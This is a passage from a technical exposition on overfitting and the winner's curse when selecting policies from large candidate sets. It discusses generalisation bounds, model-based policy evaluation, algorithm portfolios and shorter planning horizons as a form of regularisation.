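
The formula does show how the number of training problems has to grow with the set of policies. The error falls with √N and rises with √(ln M), as in the calculation for normal noise. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 for 99,020 policies would take about 76,000 training problems. Squaring the number of policies, to nearly ten billion, would raise that to about 133,000.

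For very large sets, the bound is large despite the logarithm. Ten plays on a two-armed bandit allow 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, and with 100 training problems the bound is 18.9, although no policy's regret can exceed 10. The set of weighted sums in POWER-1 is infinite because the weights can take any real value. If a computer stores each of the 16 weights in 32 bits, M is at most 2⁵¹² and the bound at T = 100 is 134. A bound above the largest possible regret is not evidence of overfitting, and Maes and colleagues found only a small gap between training and test regret for the POWER-1 sums.

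M counts the whole candidate set, including policies the search never runs. If the search had instead drawn a thousand candidates at random before any candidate was scored, M would be 1,000.

### Noise and real differences among 26,000 programs

The theory describes how much luck to expect, but not how much the candidates really differ. *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of the mixture in a large search, in this case for short programs that reward a learning agent for exploring. After discarding duplicates and invalid programs, the researchers had about 52,000 with at most seven operations. They ran about 26,000 of these, using earlier results to predict which to try next. The score was the number of different cells the agent visited in a simulated room, averaged over up to five trials.

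Most programs did poorly. Their average scores were roughly normally distributed, and so noisy that Alet and colleagues thought the differences among them were probably not significant. A tail of between 0.5% and 1% of the programs scored significantly better.

A tail of that size would not be convincing by itself, because among 26,000 equally good programs with normal errors, about 590 would score at least two standard errors above average by luck, and the luckiest would score about four above. But 13 of the top 16 programs were variants of a single design, which uses only five operations. So many variants of one design would be unlikely to reach the top by luck unless they shared favourable errors. They could share them to some extent, because each trial used the same random seed for every program.

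The results in other environments are better evidence. Alet and colleagues ran the best 2,000 programs on two other control tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. More than 90% of the programs with significantly good scores in the room also did well on each new task. The top 16 matched published methods on two simulated walking and hopping robots. So the search had found some programs that were really better, although most candidates' scores contained little information about their relative quality.

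### When a model supplies the scores

Running the winning policy on new problems in a simulator gives an uninflated score. Recent work on the winner's curse studies decisions that have no simulator. A hospital or an aid agency records which treatment each person received and what happened, but not what would have happened under another treatment. Analysts therefore often train a model to predict the missing outcomes, choose the treatment with the best prediction for each person, and report the average prediction as the benefit of the new policy.

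If a model predicts employment in 43 cities for each refugee and the policy picks the city with the highest prediction, the winner's curse applies to every refugee, and the chosen prediction tends to be too high. Averaging over a thousand refugees doesn't remove this bias, because the errors in the chosen predictions tend to be upward.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 *Management Science* papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose and evaluate the policy.

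The usual remedy is sample splitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the policy and another to evaluate it. This works if the errors are random noise, because the noise in the second sample did not influence the choice. But if the second sample is used only to train another predictive model, the two models may share a systematic error.

Bastani and colleagues prove this with a simple example. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose until the dose reaches 0.99, and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the highest true benefit is 10, the fitted line has a root-mean-square error of only about 0.6. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 9.95 and the true benefit is zero. The example assumes unlimited data without noise, so a second sample would give the same line and the same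 false prediction.

Regularisation can cause the same failure even when the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. Suppose a refugee's chance of finding work depends on a personal characteristic but not on the city, and nearly everyone in the records went to city B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect about equally between the two explanations. The resulting policy sends people with low values of the characteristic to city A, and the model predicts a gain from this although the city makes no difference. A model trained on a separate sample with the same penalty splits the effect the same way.

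Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement in the United States to see how large such errors could be, with 33,000 people in the training data and 43 locations. They generated the outcomes so that no assignment of refugees could change the expected employment rate. The prediction and evaluation method from an influential 2018 study nevertheless estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for this problem range from 22% to 75%.

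The simulation shows that the method can report large gains where there are none, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who ran the 2018 study, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by re-evaluating its policy on the real records. They used inverse probability weighting, which needs no predictions. It keeps only the people the agency actually sent where the new policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely.

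In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. In newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Several other variants gave intervals entirely above zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original result, and suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would offset the curse. The estimates agree reasonably well, but the intervals are wide enough that the predicted gains could still be substantially inflated.

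The imprecision arises because the weighting can use only refugees whose actual placement matches the new policy's choice. With 43 equally likely locations, that is about 23 in every thousand. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes accounting for this imprecision when choosing the policy. Its method considers both the predicted gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of the later evaluation. This is related to choosing by a lower confidence bound, which also penalises a candidate for uncertainty.

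The policies that do best on this trade-off usually assign treatments at random, with probabilities that depend on the person. These probabilities differ greatly from those used in the original data where the predicted benefit is large and certain, but stay close where it is uncertain, so that more of the recorded outcomes remain useful for the evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on data from a trial that sent pharmacy customers one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They used about 475,000 people to train the model and 203,000 to evaluate the policies. According to the model, sending each person the message with the best prediction would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. On the held-out people, inverse probability weighting gave an estimated increase of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The inference-aware policy had a similar estimated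 increase that was significant at the 95% level. This policy assigned a single fixed message to about half of the people and chose at random among a few for the rest.

The new method found a policy whose benefit the held-out data could confirm, though the benefit was not noticeably larger. The model's predictions remained far too optimistic for the new method's policies as well. In a simulated resettlement problem where location had no effect on who found work, none of the method's policies showed a significant gain.

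## When a larger candidate set leads to a worse choice

An inflated score does harm only if it leads to the selection of a worse policy than the best one in the set. Each added candidate increases the chance of this, but the new candidate may also be better than any already in the set.

### Two sources of loss

Let W be the winner's expected regret on new problems, and B the expected regret of the best candidate in the set. Let A be the expected regret of the best policy of all, whether or not the set contains it. The winner's shortfall is then the sum of two losses:

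W − A = (B − A) + (W − B)

The first loss, B − A, is the approximation error of learning theory. It comes from good policies missing from the set, so adding candidates can reduce it but never increase it. The second loss, W − B, is the estimation error. It comes from choosing wrongly within the set, and it can rise as the set grows.

Suppose A is 1.7, and a small set has B = 2.1 and W = 2.2. A larger set lowers B to 1.8. If W falls to 2.0, the larger set is better, even though the loss from choosing wrongly doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If W rises to 2.4, the small set is better. Experiments usually measure only W. When Maes and colleagues increased the number of weights from 16 to 81 and regret fell slightly, the gain from better candidates must have been at least as large as any increase in the loss from choosing wrongly.

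The second loss also includes insufficient search, where the search never runs the best candidate. A more thorough search makes this less likely, but it also runs more candidates that could win by luck. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, studied this trade-off in programs that learn theories from examples. They started with a narrow search and widened it step by step until it met a stopping criterion. The resulting theories were often more accurate than those from either a greedy search or a moderately extensive one.

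### A policy that memorises the training problems

The loss from choosing wrongly can be extreme when the candidate set contains every possible policy. Tamar and colleagues give an example with two arms that each give a fixed reward on every play. For each problem, the two rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A sensible policy plays each arm once and then stays with the better one.

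A memorising policy stores a list of all the training problems. It plays the first arm once and looks up the reward in the list. Two training problems are unlikely to give exactly the same reward for that arm, so the reward identifies the problem, and the policy plays the better arm from then on. If the reward is not on the list, the policy tries the second arm too and then plays the worse arm for the rest of the game.

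The table gives the average regret of these policies over 100 plays.

| Policy | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Play each arm once, then the better one | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Memorising policy | 0.17 | 33.0 |
| Random play | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Selecting by average regret favours the memorising policy over the sensible one, because the memorising policy never has to try the second arm to learn about it on the training problems. On new problems, the memorising policy has twice the regret of random play. Drawing more training problems does not help, because the candidate set also contains a policy that has memorised a longer list of problems.

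The candidate sets in the bandit experiments could not contain such a policy, because a formula with seven symbols is too short to list 100 problems. The problems were also hard to recognise, because every reward was 0 or 1. Even without randomness, a policy would need at least seven such rewards to tell 100 problems apart. With random rewards, a policy needs thousands of plays to distinguish an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.60 from one that does so with probability 0.61.

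### How many training problems the set of all policies needs

When only finitely many rewards are possible, the finite-class bound from the previous section applies even to the set of all deterministic policies. Tamar and colleagues state it for the policy that does best on the training problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected regret exceeds that of the best policy by at most

c × T × √(2 ln(2M/δ) / N)

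where c is the largest possible cost of one step and M is the number of deterministic policies. For c = 1, this is twice the earlier bound on the error of a single score. The factor of two arises because the winner's score may be too good while the best policy's score is too bad.

The number of candidate policies, M, is enormous because each policy must specify an action for every possible history. With S states, A actions and C possible costs, the number of histories grows roughly like (S × A × C)ᵀ, where T is the horizon, and M is A raised to the number of histories. The logarithm of M, which determines how many training problems the bound requires, therefore grows exponentially with T.

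With two arms that pay 0 or 1, each play adds one of four possible entries to the history, since the gambler plays one of two arms and either wins or loses. There is one possible history before the first play, 4 before the second and 16 before the third. A policy for ten plays therefore needs an instruction for each of

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

histories, which gives 2³⁴⁹⁵²⁵ deterministic policies, a number with more than 105,000 digits. Most of these policies differ only in instructions they never use. A policy that starts with the first arm, for instance, never needs its instructions for games that start with the second. Only 2¹⁰²³ of them actually play differently, which is the number given earlier.

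The bound requires about 48 million training problems with the larger count, and about 143,000 with the smaller, to ensure with 95% confidence that the winner's regret is within 1 of the best policy's. Extending the game from 10 plays to 20 raises the requirement to about 580 million, even with the smaller count.

Tamar and colleagues also prove that no better analysis could remove the exponential growth in general. They construct 2ᵀ equally likely problems, each with its own string of T binary digits. For T steps the agent can only observe the digits of its problem one by one, with a small chance of error in each. It then chooses between two actions, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 1. Which action has the lower loss depends on the string, and need not follow any pattern.

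After 2ᵀ random draws, about 37% of the problems have not appeared in the training sample. If a coin toss decided the right action in each problem, the sample contains no information about the right action in the missing ones. The selected policy therefore gets about half of them wrong, for an expected regret of about 0.18. This happens with 1,024 training problems at T = 10 and with more than a billion at T = 30.

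No selection rule could do better here, because the right action in one problem gives no information about the right action in another, and the agent gets only one attempt at each. Tamar and colleagues note that if the agent faced the same problem k times in a row, it could try one action, see the cost and choose correctly from then on. That policy needs no training problems and makes at most one mistake in k attempts. Bandits are more like this repeated version. UCB1 performs reasonably on any bandit without training because it can learn about the arms while it plays.

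The bound can also be much better when the problems have a simple structure. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, first estimate the problem distribution by smoothing over the training problems, and then find the best policy for the estimated distribution. Their bound grows only linearly with the horizon. If d numbers describe each problem and the true distribution has no abrupt jumps, the bound shrinks with the number of training problems roughly like

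(ln N / N)^(1/(d + 2))

Two success probabilities describe a two-armed bandit, so d is 2 at any horizon, and halving the bound takes about 16 times as many training problems. When ten numbers describe each problem, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many. The smoothing is a form of regularisation, but it does not exclude any policy in advance. Selecting from the same very large candidate set can therefore take far fewer training problems under one problem distribution than under another.

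### Why the number of policies can mislead

Counting policies doesn't help with an infinite set, such as all weighted sums with 16 real-valued weights. Bartlett and Tewari (2006), in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, prove that a search can still choose safely from many such sets. Their search picks a policy by its average performance in simulations of one environment with random starting states. The random draw of a problem can count as part of the starting state, so the result also covers policy selection over many problems.

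In their theorem, the number of simulations required grows, apart from a logarithmic factor, in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters, the horizon, and the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute one step. It does not depend on the number of state variables.

The proof uses the pseudodimension, which measures how flexibly a set of policies can fit a sample. It is the largest number of simulated runs for which the set can produce every combination of high and low scores, with a separate threshold for each run. A memorising policy needs this flexibility because it has to do well on exactly the runs in the sample. A short calculation with few parameters can produce only a limited number of combinations. The pseudodimension is at most 4p(6τT + 3) for p parameters, a horizon of T and at most τ operations for each part of a step.

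Going from 16 weights to 81 gives about five times as many parameters and can increase the computation by about the same factor, so this guarantee might require up to 25 times as many training problems. That is only an upper bound, however, and the bandit experiments showed no sign that so many were needed.

The limit on computation is essential. Bartlett and Tewari show this with an environment whose state is a number between −1 and 1, and whose reward equals the state. Each policy has a finite list of starting states. From a state on its list, the policy moves to 0 and stays there. From any other positive state, it moves to just below 0 and then to −1, where it stays. After one step all the policies look nearly the same, but after two steps they differ as much as policies that memorise different lists.

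In a second example, a single number encodes the whole list in its digits. Measured on single steps, this set has a pseudodimension of only 1. Yet for every selection method and every sample size, there is a distribution of starting positions on which the expected regret is close to γ²/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to rewards at each step. With γ = 0.9, the regret is about 8.1, while a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10 in total. A policy with one adjustable number is therefore not necessarily simple. The constant C in UCB1 does not cause this problem because the formula uses it only as a multiplier, not as an encoded list.

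### Portfolios of solver settings and heuristics

The clearest experimental case of a larger candidate set leading to a worse choice comes from algorithm portfolios. A portfolio is a small collection of settings for a piece of software, and a selector chooses which setting to use for each new problem. The portfolio and selector together form one policy, so a larger portfolio means a larger candidate set.

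Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, prove that the difference between average performance on the training problems and expected performance on new ones is at most of the order of

H × √((d + κ log t) / N)

apart from further logarithmic factors. The symbols mean the following:

- H is the range of the performance measure.
- N is the number of training problems.
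- κ is the number of settings in the portfolio.
- t limits how finely performance depends on the setting. On any one problem, performance stays constant over ranges of the setting and jumps between them, and t is the largest number of such ranges.
- d is the Natarajan dimension of the set of selectors, a measure of their flexibility. It is the largest number of problems for which one can name two different settings per problem and find a selector for every combination of those choices.

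With a flexible selector, d also grows with the portfolio. For example, if the selector predicts each setting's performance with a linear formula in m features of the problem, d is of the order of m × κ.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as H × √((d + κ)/N), again apart from logarithmic factors, so a simple selector does not prevent overfitting. In their example, every problem is a number between 0 and 1, and a setting succeeds if it is at least as large as the problem. The selector divides the range into κ equal intervals and uses the first setting for problems in the first interval, the second for those in the second, and so on. The selector's rule is fixed, but each of the κ settings can lie just above or just below a given training problem, so the portfolio can produce any pattern of successes and failures on κ problems.

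Their experiment used CPLEX, a commercial program for integer programming (optimisation with variables restricted to whole numbers). CPLEX splits each problem into smaller ones, forming a search tree, and a smaller tree usually means less work. They tuned one parameter between 0 and 1 that affects which variable CPLEX splits on next. The problems were artificial auctions in which bidders want bundles of goods. Half had 200 bids for 100 goods, and the rest had 400 bids for 200.

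They built the portfolio one setting at a time, using 1,000 problems. At each step, they added the setting that most reduced average tree size, assuming each problem used the best setting in the portfolio. They then used a separate training set to fit one model per setting, which predicted tree size from 140 features of the problem. For each problem, the selector used the setting with the smallest predicted tree. They varied the number of problems used to train these models from 100 to 200,000 and tested the resulting selectors on 10,000 new problems.

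With 200,000 training problems, the trees on new problems kept shrinking as the portfolio grew from 1 setting to 10, although the gap between training and test performance widened. With 100 or 1,000 training problems and portfolios of up to 20 settings, test performance first improved and then worsened as the portfolio grew. Balcan and colleagues show this decline in a graph but give no numbers for where it begins or how large it is.

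The experiment separates the two losses unusually well. A perfect selector, which always uses the best setting in the portfolio, can only benefit from more settings, so the downturn must come from choosing wrongly. Because every training set used the same portfolio, the errors came from the selector and not from the choice of settings to include in the portfolio.

More recent work has language models write whole sets of heuristics. In *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved sets of ten for three tasks, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a group of cities. The search keeps heuristics that do well on problems where the others do badly, even if their average performance is mediocre. They trained on 128 problems with 10 to 200 clustered cities and tested on new problems with evenly spread cities. The table shows how much longer the routes were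 than a strong conventional solver's.

| Heuristics | 50 cities | 500 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Best single heuristic from an earlier method | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Best set of ten from an earlier method | 7.9% | 15.7% |
| EoH-S set of ten | 4.0% | 11.1% |

These gains on new problems show that the choice of the ten heuristics generalised, even to a different distribution. But the score counts only the best of the ten results on each test problem, so it doesn't test the selector, which is where the CPLEX experiment went wrong. Adding a heuristic can therefore never worsen a set's score. Someone planning a route can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest result. That is impossible in online bin packing, another of the three tasks, because each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives.

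*EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with the same kind of scoring. For the earlier method ReEvo on routes through 200 cities, taking the best of ten heuristics instead of the single best one reduced the excess length from 16.6% to 14.3%.

The EoH-S experiments also compared sets of different sizes on the bin-packing training problems. Sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 heuristics used 3.33%, 3.26%, 3.39% and 3.37% more bins than the theoretical minimum. Overfitting cannot explain why the two larger sets did worse, because these results are from the training problems. Each search evaluated 2,000 heuristics regardless of set size, which may have been too few for the larger sets. The differences are also small enough to be chance.

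### One strong candidate or a thousand weak ones

Adding just one candidate can improve the choice considerably. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) studies selection from logged data, where a method cannot run the candidates and must estimate their value from records of another policy's actions. In the paper's artificial environment, each run has three decisions, and the policy that produced the records had access to a hidden state that the candidates did not. This makes it hard to tell whether an action or the hidden state caused a reward.

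The initial candidate set had six simple policies, such as always taking the same action or choosing at random. A pessimistic method, which lowers each estimate by a penalty for uncertainty, chose worse as the data increased. Its mean regret compared with the best of the six rose from 0.095 with 2,000 recorded runs to 0.180 with 128,000. Over the same range, the mean regret of a method that picked the highest estimate fell from 0.089 to zero.

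They then added a seventh candidate that imitates the recorded behaviour, taking each action as often as it was taken after the same observation in the records. With 128,000 runs, the pessimistic method's mean regret fell from 0.181 to 0.036, with both figures measured against the best of all seven candidates. The method chose the imitating policy in 16 of 20 repetitions. In five new environments, mean regret fell from 0.261 to 0.040.

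The imitating policy was a strong candidate because the policy that generated the records took a highly rewarded action 95% of the time. When Sayah Varg and colleagues swapped the rewards of the two actions, imitation became a poor strategy. Adding the imitating policy to the candidate set then made the choice worse in four of the five environments and left it unchanged in the fifth. Mean regret rose from 0.137 to 0.269, but the 95% interval for the increase includes zero. In a simpler test using stroke trial outcomes, with one decision per patient, adding the imitating policy made no measurable difference to survival.

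This study is only indirect evidence about large candidate sets. It compares six candidates with seven, and the wrong choices came from a biased scoring method that more data did not correct, rather than from too few training problems. It does show that the quality of an added candidate can matter far more than the increase in the size of the set.

Sayah Varg and colleagues also prove that if every score is within ε of the truth, adding candidates can make the winner worse by at most 2ε. A new candidate replaces the old winner only if its score is at least as good, so if it is really worse, the errors in the two scores must account for the whole difference. The limit holds for any number of added candidates, but ε has to cover the largest error in any candidate's score, which tends to grow with the number of candidates.

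Whether a larger set helps therefore depends on how good the added candidates are and whether there are enough training problems to tell them apart. Suppose a set contains one policy with an expected regret of 2.0, and someone adds 1,000 with an expected regret of 2.5. As in the earlier illustration, 100 training problems give each score a standard error of 0.2, and the errors are independent and normal. The search then picks one of the worse policies about 76% of the time. With 400 training problems, the standard error is 0.1, and it does so about 5% of the time.

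If the added policies had an expected regret of 3.5, the search would almost never select one, even with 100 training problems. If just one added policy had an expected regret of 1.0, the search would almost always select it, however many of the others were mediocre.

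## Regularising by restricting which policies can be chosen

If a candidate set is too large, some of the policies can be removed before any are scored. This makes a wrong choice among the remaining policies less likely, but it can also remove the best one. The seven-symbol limit in the formula search was one such restriction. The clearest worked example is planning in a model estimated from data, where the discount factor controls how many different policies the planner could choose.

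### Planning in an estimated model

In a Markov decision process, an agent is always in one of a set of states S and chooses from a set of actions A. The expected reward and the probability of each possible next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy therefore needs only one action for each state, which gives |A|^|S| deterministic policies, or 1,024 with 10 states and 2 actions.

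The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, and a policy's value is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. Researchers often treat this total, 1/(1 − γ), as the length of the planning horizon in steps.

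A planner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from records. If an action led to a particular state in three of four recorded attempts, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.75. The planner then finds the policy with the highest value in the model, as if the model were correct. That policy may exploit errors in the model, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls "planner overfitting". For example, an action that works half of the time may have worked in both recorded attempts. The model then treats it as certain to work, and the chosen policy may depend on it.

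This setting closely resembles policy selection, except that there is only one problem and the sample consists of observed steps instead of training problems. A policy's value in the model corresponds to its training score, and its value in the real environment corresponds to its performance on new data.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed a simple way to reduce planner overfitting. The planner uses a discount factor, γ, that is smaller than the task's true discount factor, γ_eval, so it gives distant rewards less weight than they have when the policy is evaluated.

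### Why a smaller discount leaves fewer policies

Suppose a planner is given the rewards but must estimate the transition probabilities from data. With a discount factor of zero, it picks the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, so only one policy can result, whatever the data, unless two actions tie. With a larger discount factor, the choice also depends on where each action leads, so different estimates of the transitions can produce different policies.

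Jiang and colleagues prove that raising the discount never removes a policy from the set of those that could be optimal. The argument works by slowing the environment down. Take discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 as an example:

1. Suppose a policy is optimal with a discount of 0.5 under some transition probabilities.
2. Change the environment so that at each step it stays in the same state with probability 8/9, and otherwise moves as before.
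3. In the slowed environment, with a discount of 0.9, every policy has exactly five times its original value. The longer horizon makes up for the slower movement.
4. The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged, and the same policy is optimal in the slowed environment with a discount of 0.9.

For any two discounts γ < γ′, the right probability of staying put is (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ).

With a discount close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies could be optimal. The proof uses two states, one that offers the highest reward and another whose best reward is lower, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches first. For any choice of actions in the remaining states, the transitions can be set so that the chosen actions lead to the better state and all others lead to the worse one. At such a discount, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate loss, so the chosen actions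 are optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, this gives at least 2⁸ = 256 policies, a quarter of the 1,024 possible.

The proof allows any transition probabilities, including specially constructed ones. Arumugam and colleagues instead drew transition probabilities at random and counted the policies that were optimal under them, stopping when 5,000 draws in a row had produced no new policy. They summarise the count as roughly 11 × e^γ − 10, where γ is the discount. This gives 1 at a discount of 0, 8 at 0.5 and only 20 at 0.99. Part of the difference from 256 may arise because their calculation ran for ten rounds and so looked only ten steps ahead. Because the count grows gradually with the discount, adjusting the discount can tighten or loosen the restriction by degrees.

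### The bound on the loss

The loss from planning in the estimated model is the value of the truly optimal policy minus the value of the chosen one, both measured in the real environment with the true discount. Jiang and colleagues take the largest such loss over all starting states. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

R × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A|M/δ) / (2n))

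where R is the largest reward, M is the number of policies that could be optimal with discount γ, and n is the number of times the data record each action in each state. Rewards cannot be negative.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ_eval) and 1/(1 − γ), and is zero when the planner uses the true discount. The second term comes from errors in the model, and its square-root factor is the same as in the finite-class bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because values can be that large, and the other because an error in predicting one step affects every later step. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the bound of Tamar and colleagues.

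The table gives the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount of 0.99 and 95% confidence. It uses the estimated policy counts from the previous paragraphs. No policy's actual loss can exceed 100.

| Planning discount | Cost of short-sightedness | Model error, n = 25 | Model error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 87 | 1.4 |
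| 0.99 | 0 | 8,791 | 139 |

The total is lowest at a discount of zero with 25 samples of each action in each state, and at 0.9 with 100,000. With enough data, it is lowest at the true discount.

The number of policies hardly matters in these figures. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² grows from 2 to 20,000 as the discount rises from 0 to 0.99, whereas increasing the number of possible policies from one to all 1,024 would raise the square root by only 43%. Arumugam and colleagues also observe that the pattern depends little on the estimated policy count. The theorem therefore supports short horizons mostly because errors add up over long ones, and only slightly because short horizons leave fewer possible policies.

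The theorem also assumes known rewards. If the planner had to estimate the rewards too, any policy could be optimal at any discount, so lowering the discount would no longer reduce the count. Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound for that case, based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. In 10,000 random problems this measure rose with the discount, but they did not prove that it always does.

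### The effect in experiments

For their main experiment in 2015, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 randomly chosen states, mean rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the true discount was 0.99. For every problem, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories), with each trajectory taking ten random actions from a random starting state. They then planned with 11 discounts from 0 to 0.99.

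The loss was lowest at an intermediate discount. Averaged over the problems, the best discount stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which implies a horizon of less than three steps, while the true discount implies 100. The best discount rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly all of the individual problems.

A related experiment compared performance in the model with performance in the real environment. As the planning discount rose, the training loss fell steadily, while the test loss fell and then rose. This is overfitting in the strict sense, because the largest discount led to a worse choice of policy than an intermediate one.

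The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could sample only some of the possible futures. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planner that builds a tree of sampled futures from the current state, on the standard RockSample benchmark. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sampled futures, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

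The bound predicts the direction of these effects but not the amount of data at which they occur. Arumugam and colleagues calculate that it favours an intermediate discount only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. It favours a discount of zero with fewer samples and the true discount with more. The experiments used 5 to 50 trajectories, or 50 to 500 observed steps in total, an average of 2.5 to 25 for each action in each state.

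The lower limit of 50,000 samples seems too high. At that sample size, the formula as printed already gives a smaller maximum loss for the intermediate discount of 0.9 (about 92 out of 100) than for a discount of zero (about 99). But such a weak guarantee is of little use, and at the sample sizes in the experiments the formula still gives the smallest maximum loss for a discount of zero.

Much of the mismatch comes from the first term, which is calculated as if a short-sighted planner loses nearly everything beyond its horizon. The planner loses far less in these random problems because every action leads to a random mixture of states, so the action's influence fades within a few steps.

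*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) gives a bound that takes this into account. The bound depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, and on how much the best achievable value differs between states. Suppose that switching actions changes the probability of any set of next states by at most 5 percentage points, and that the best achievable values of any two states differ by at most 1 at the planning discount. Planning with a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.99 then reduces the value by at most 7.6, compared with 90 in the table.

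### Forced random actions and smaller networks

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment on random problems and then tried two other restrictions. The first was to plan as if the agent would take a random action with probability ε at every step. This lowers the value of plans that depend on a precise sequence of actions, so the planner has less to gain from a particular error in the model.

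They tried values of ε from 0 to 1, and the results were nearly a mirror image of those for the discount. Loss was lowest at an intermediate ε, and the best ε fell as the data increased. The two methods may work in the same way, since a series of random actions makes distant states harder to predict and so reduces their weight in the plan. The bounds on the value lost to each restriction are also similar. With a true discount of 0.99, acting at random 10% of the time loses at most 92, and planning with a discount of 0.89 loses at most 91.

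The second restriction limited the size of the policy and was tested on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. Arumugam and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, trained a neural network on them to predict what each action would do, and then trained policies inside this learned model. Each policy was a network with one hidden layer of between 1 and 2,000 units. Averaged over 40 runs, performance in the learned model kept improving as the layer grew, but performance in the real simulation declined beyond about 250 units.

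Eight million recorded steps is a large sample, so the model's errors probably came as much from its small network, with 32 units in each hidden layer, as from a shortage of data. More data of the same kind might not have removed them. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of the candidate set's size from that of how thoroughly it was searched, because a larger policy network can be easier to train.

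The three restrictions all fit one general theorem. Consider any set of policies, any real environment and any model of it. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing the policy in the set with the highest value in the model is at most

(value of the best policy of all − value of the best policy in the set) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set)

The proof uses the same argument that Sayah Varg and colleagues used to derive their limit on the harm from added candidates. The two parts are the two losses from the previous section, except that an upper limit replaces the loss from choosing wrongly. That limit never falls as the set grows. A larger set won't necessarily perform worse, because the policy with the largest error may be one that no planner would choose.

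Restricting the set of policies also usually cannot guarantee that the model ranks the remaining ones correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that if the set contains a continuous range of policies in every direction, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the set correctly or treats them all as equal. This result covers the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones. Even for finite sets, the paper found no general condition that rules out exploitation.

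Model error does little damage when the horizon is short enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.01. With a horizon of up to 11 steps (a discount factor of about 0.91), the model can never rate one policy more than 1 unit better than another when it is really more than 1 unit worse. Reducing the error to 0.0025 extends this horizon to 21 steps. This supports planning less far ahead when data are scarce, but the guarantee applies to rewards discounted at the shorter horizon. A policy can be ranked correctly on those rewards and still be poor over the longer horizon that matters.

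### Hidden information and expert demonstrations

How much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on how much it can observe. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. For each problem they found the discount above which the optimal policy no longer changes. This threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. An agent that cannot tell any states apart loses nothing by planning with a discount of zero, because no action can lead to a situation it would recognise as better.

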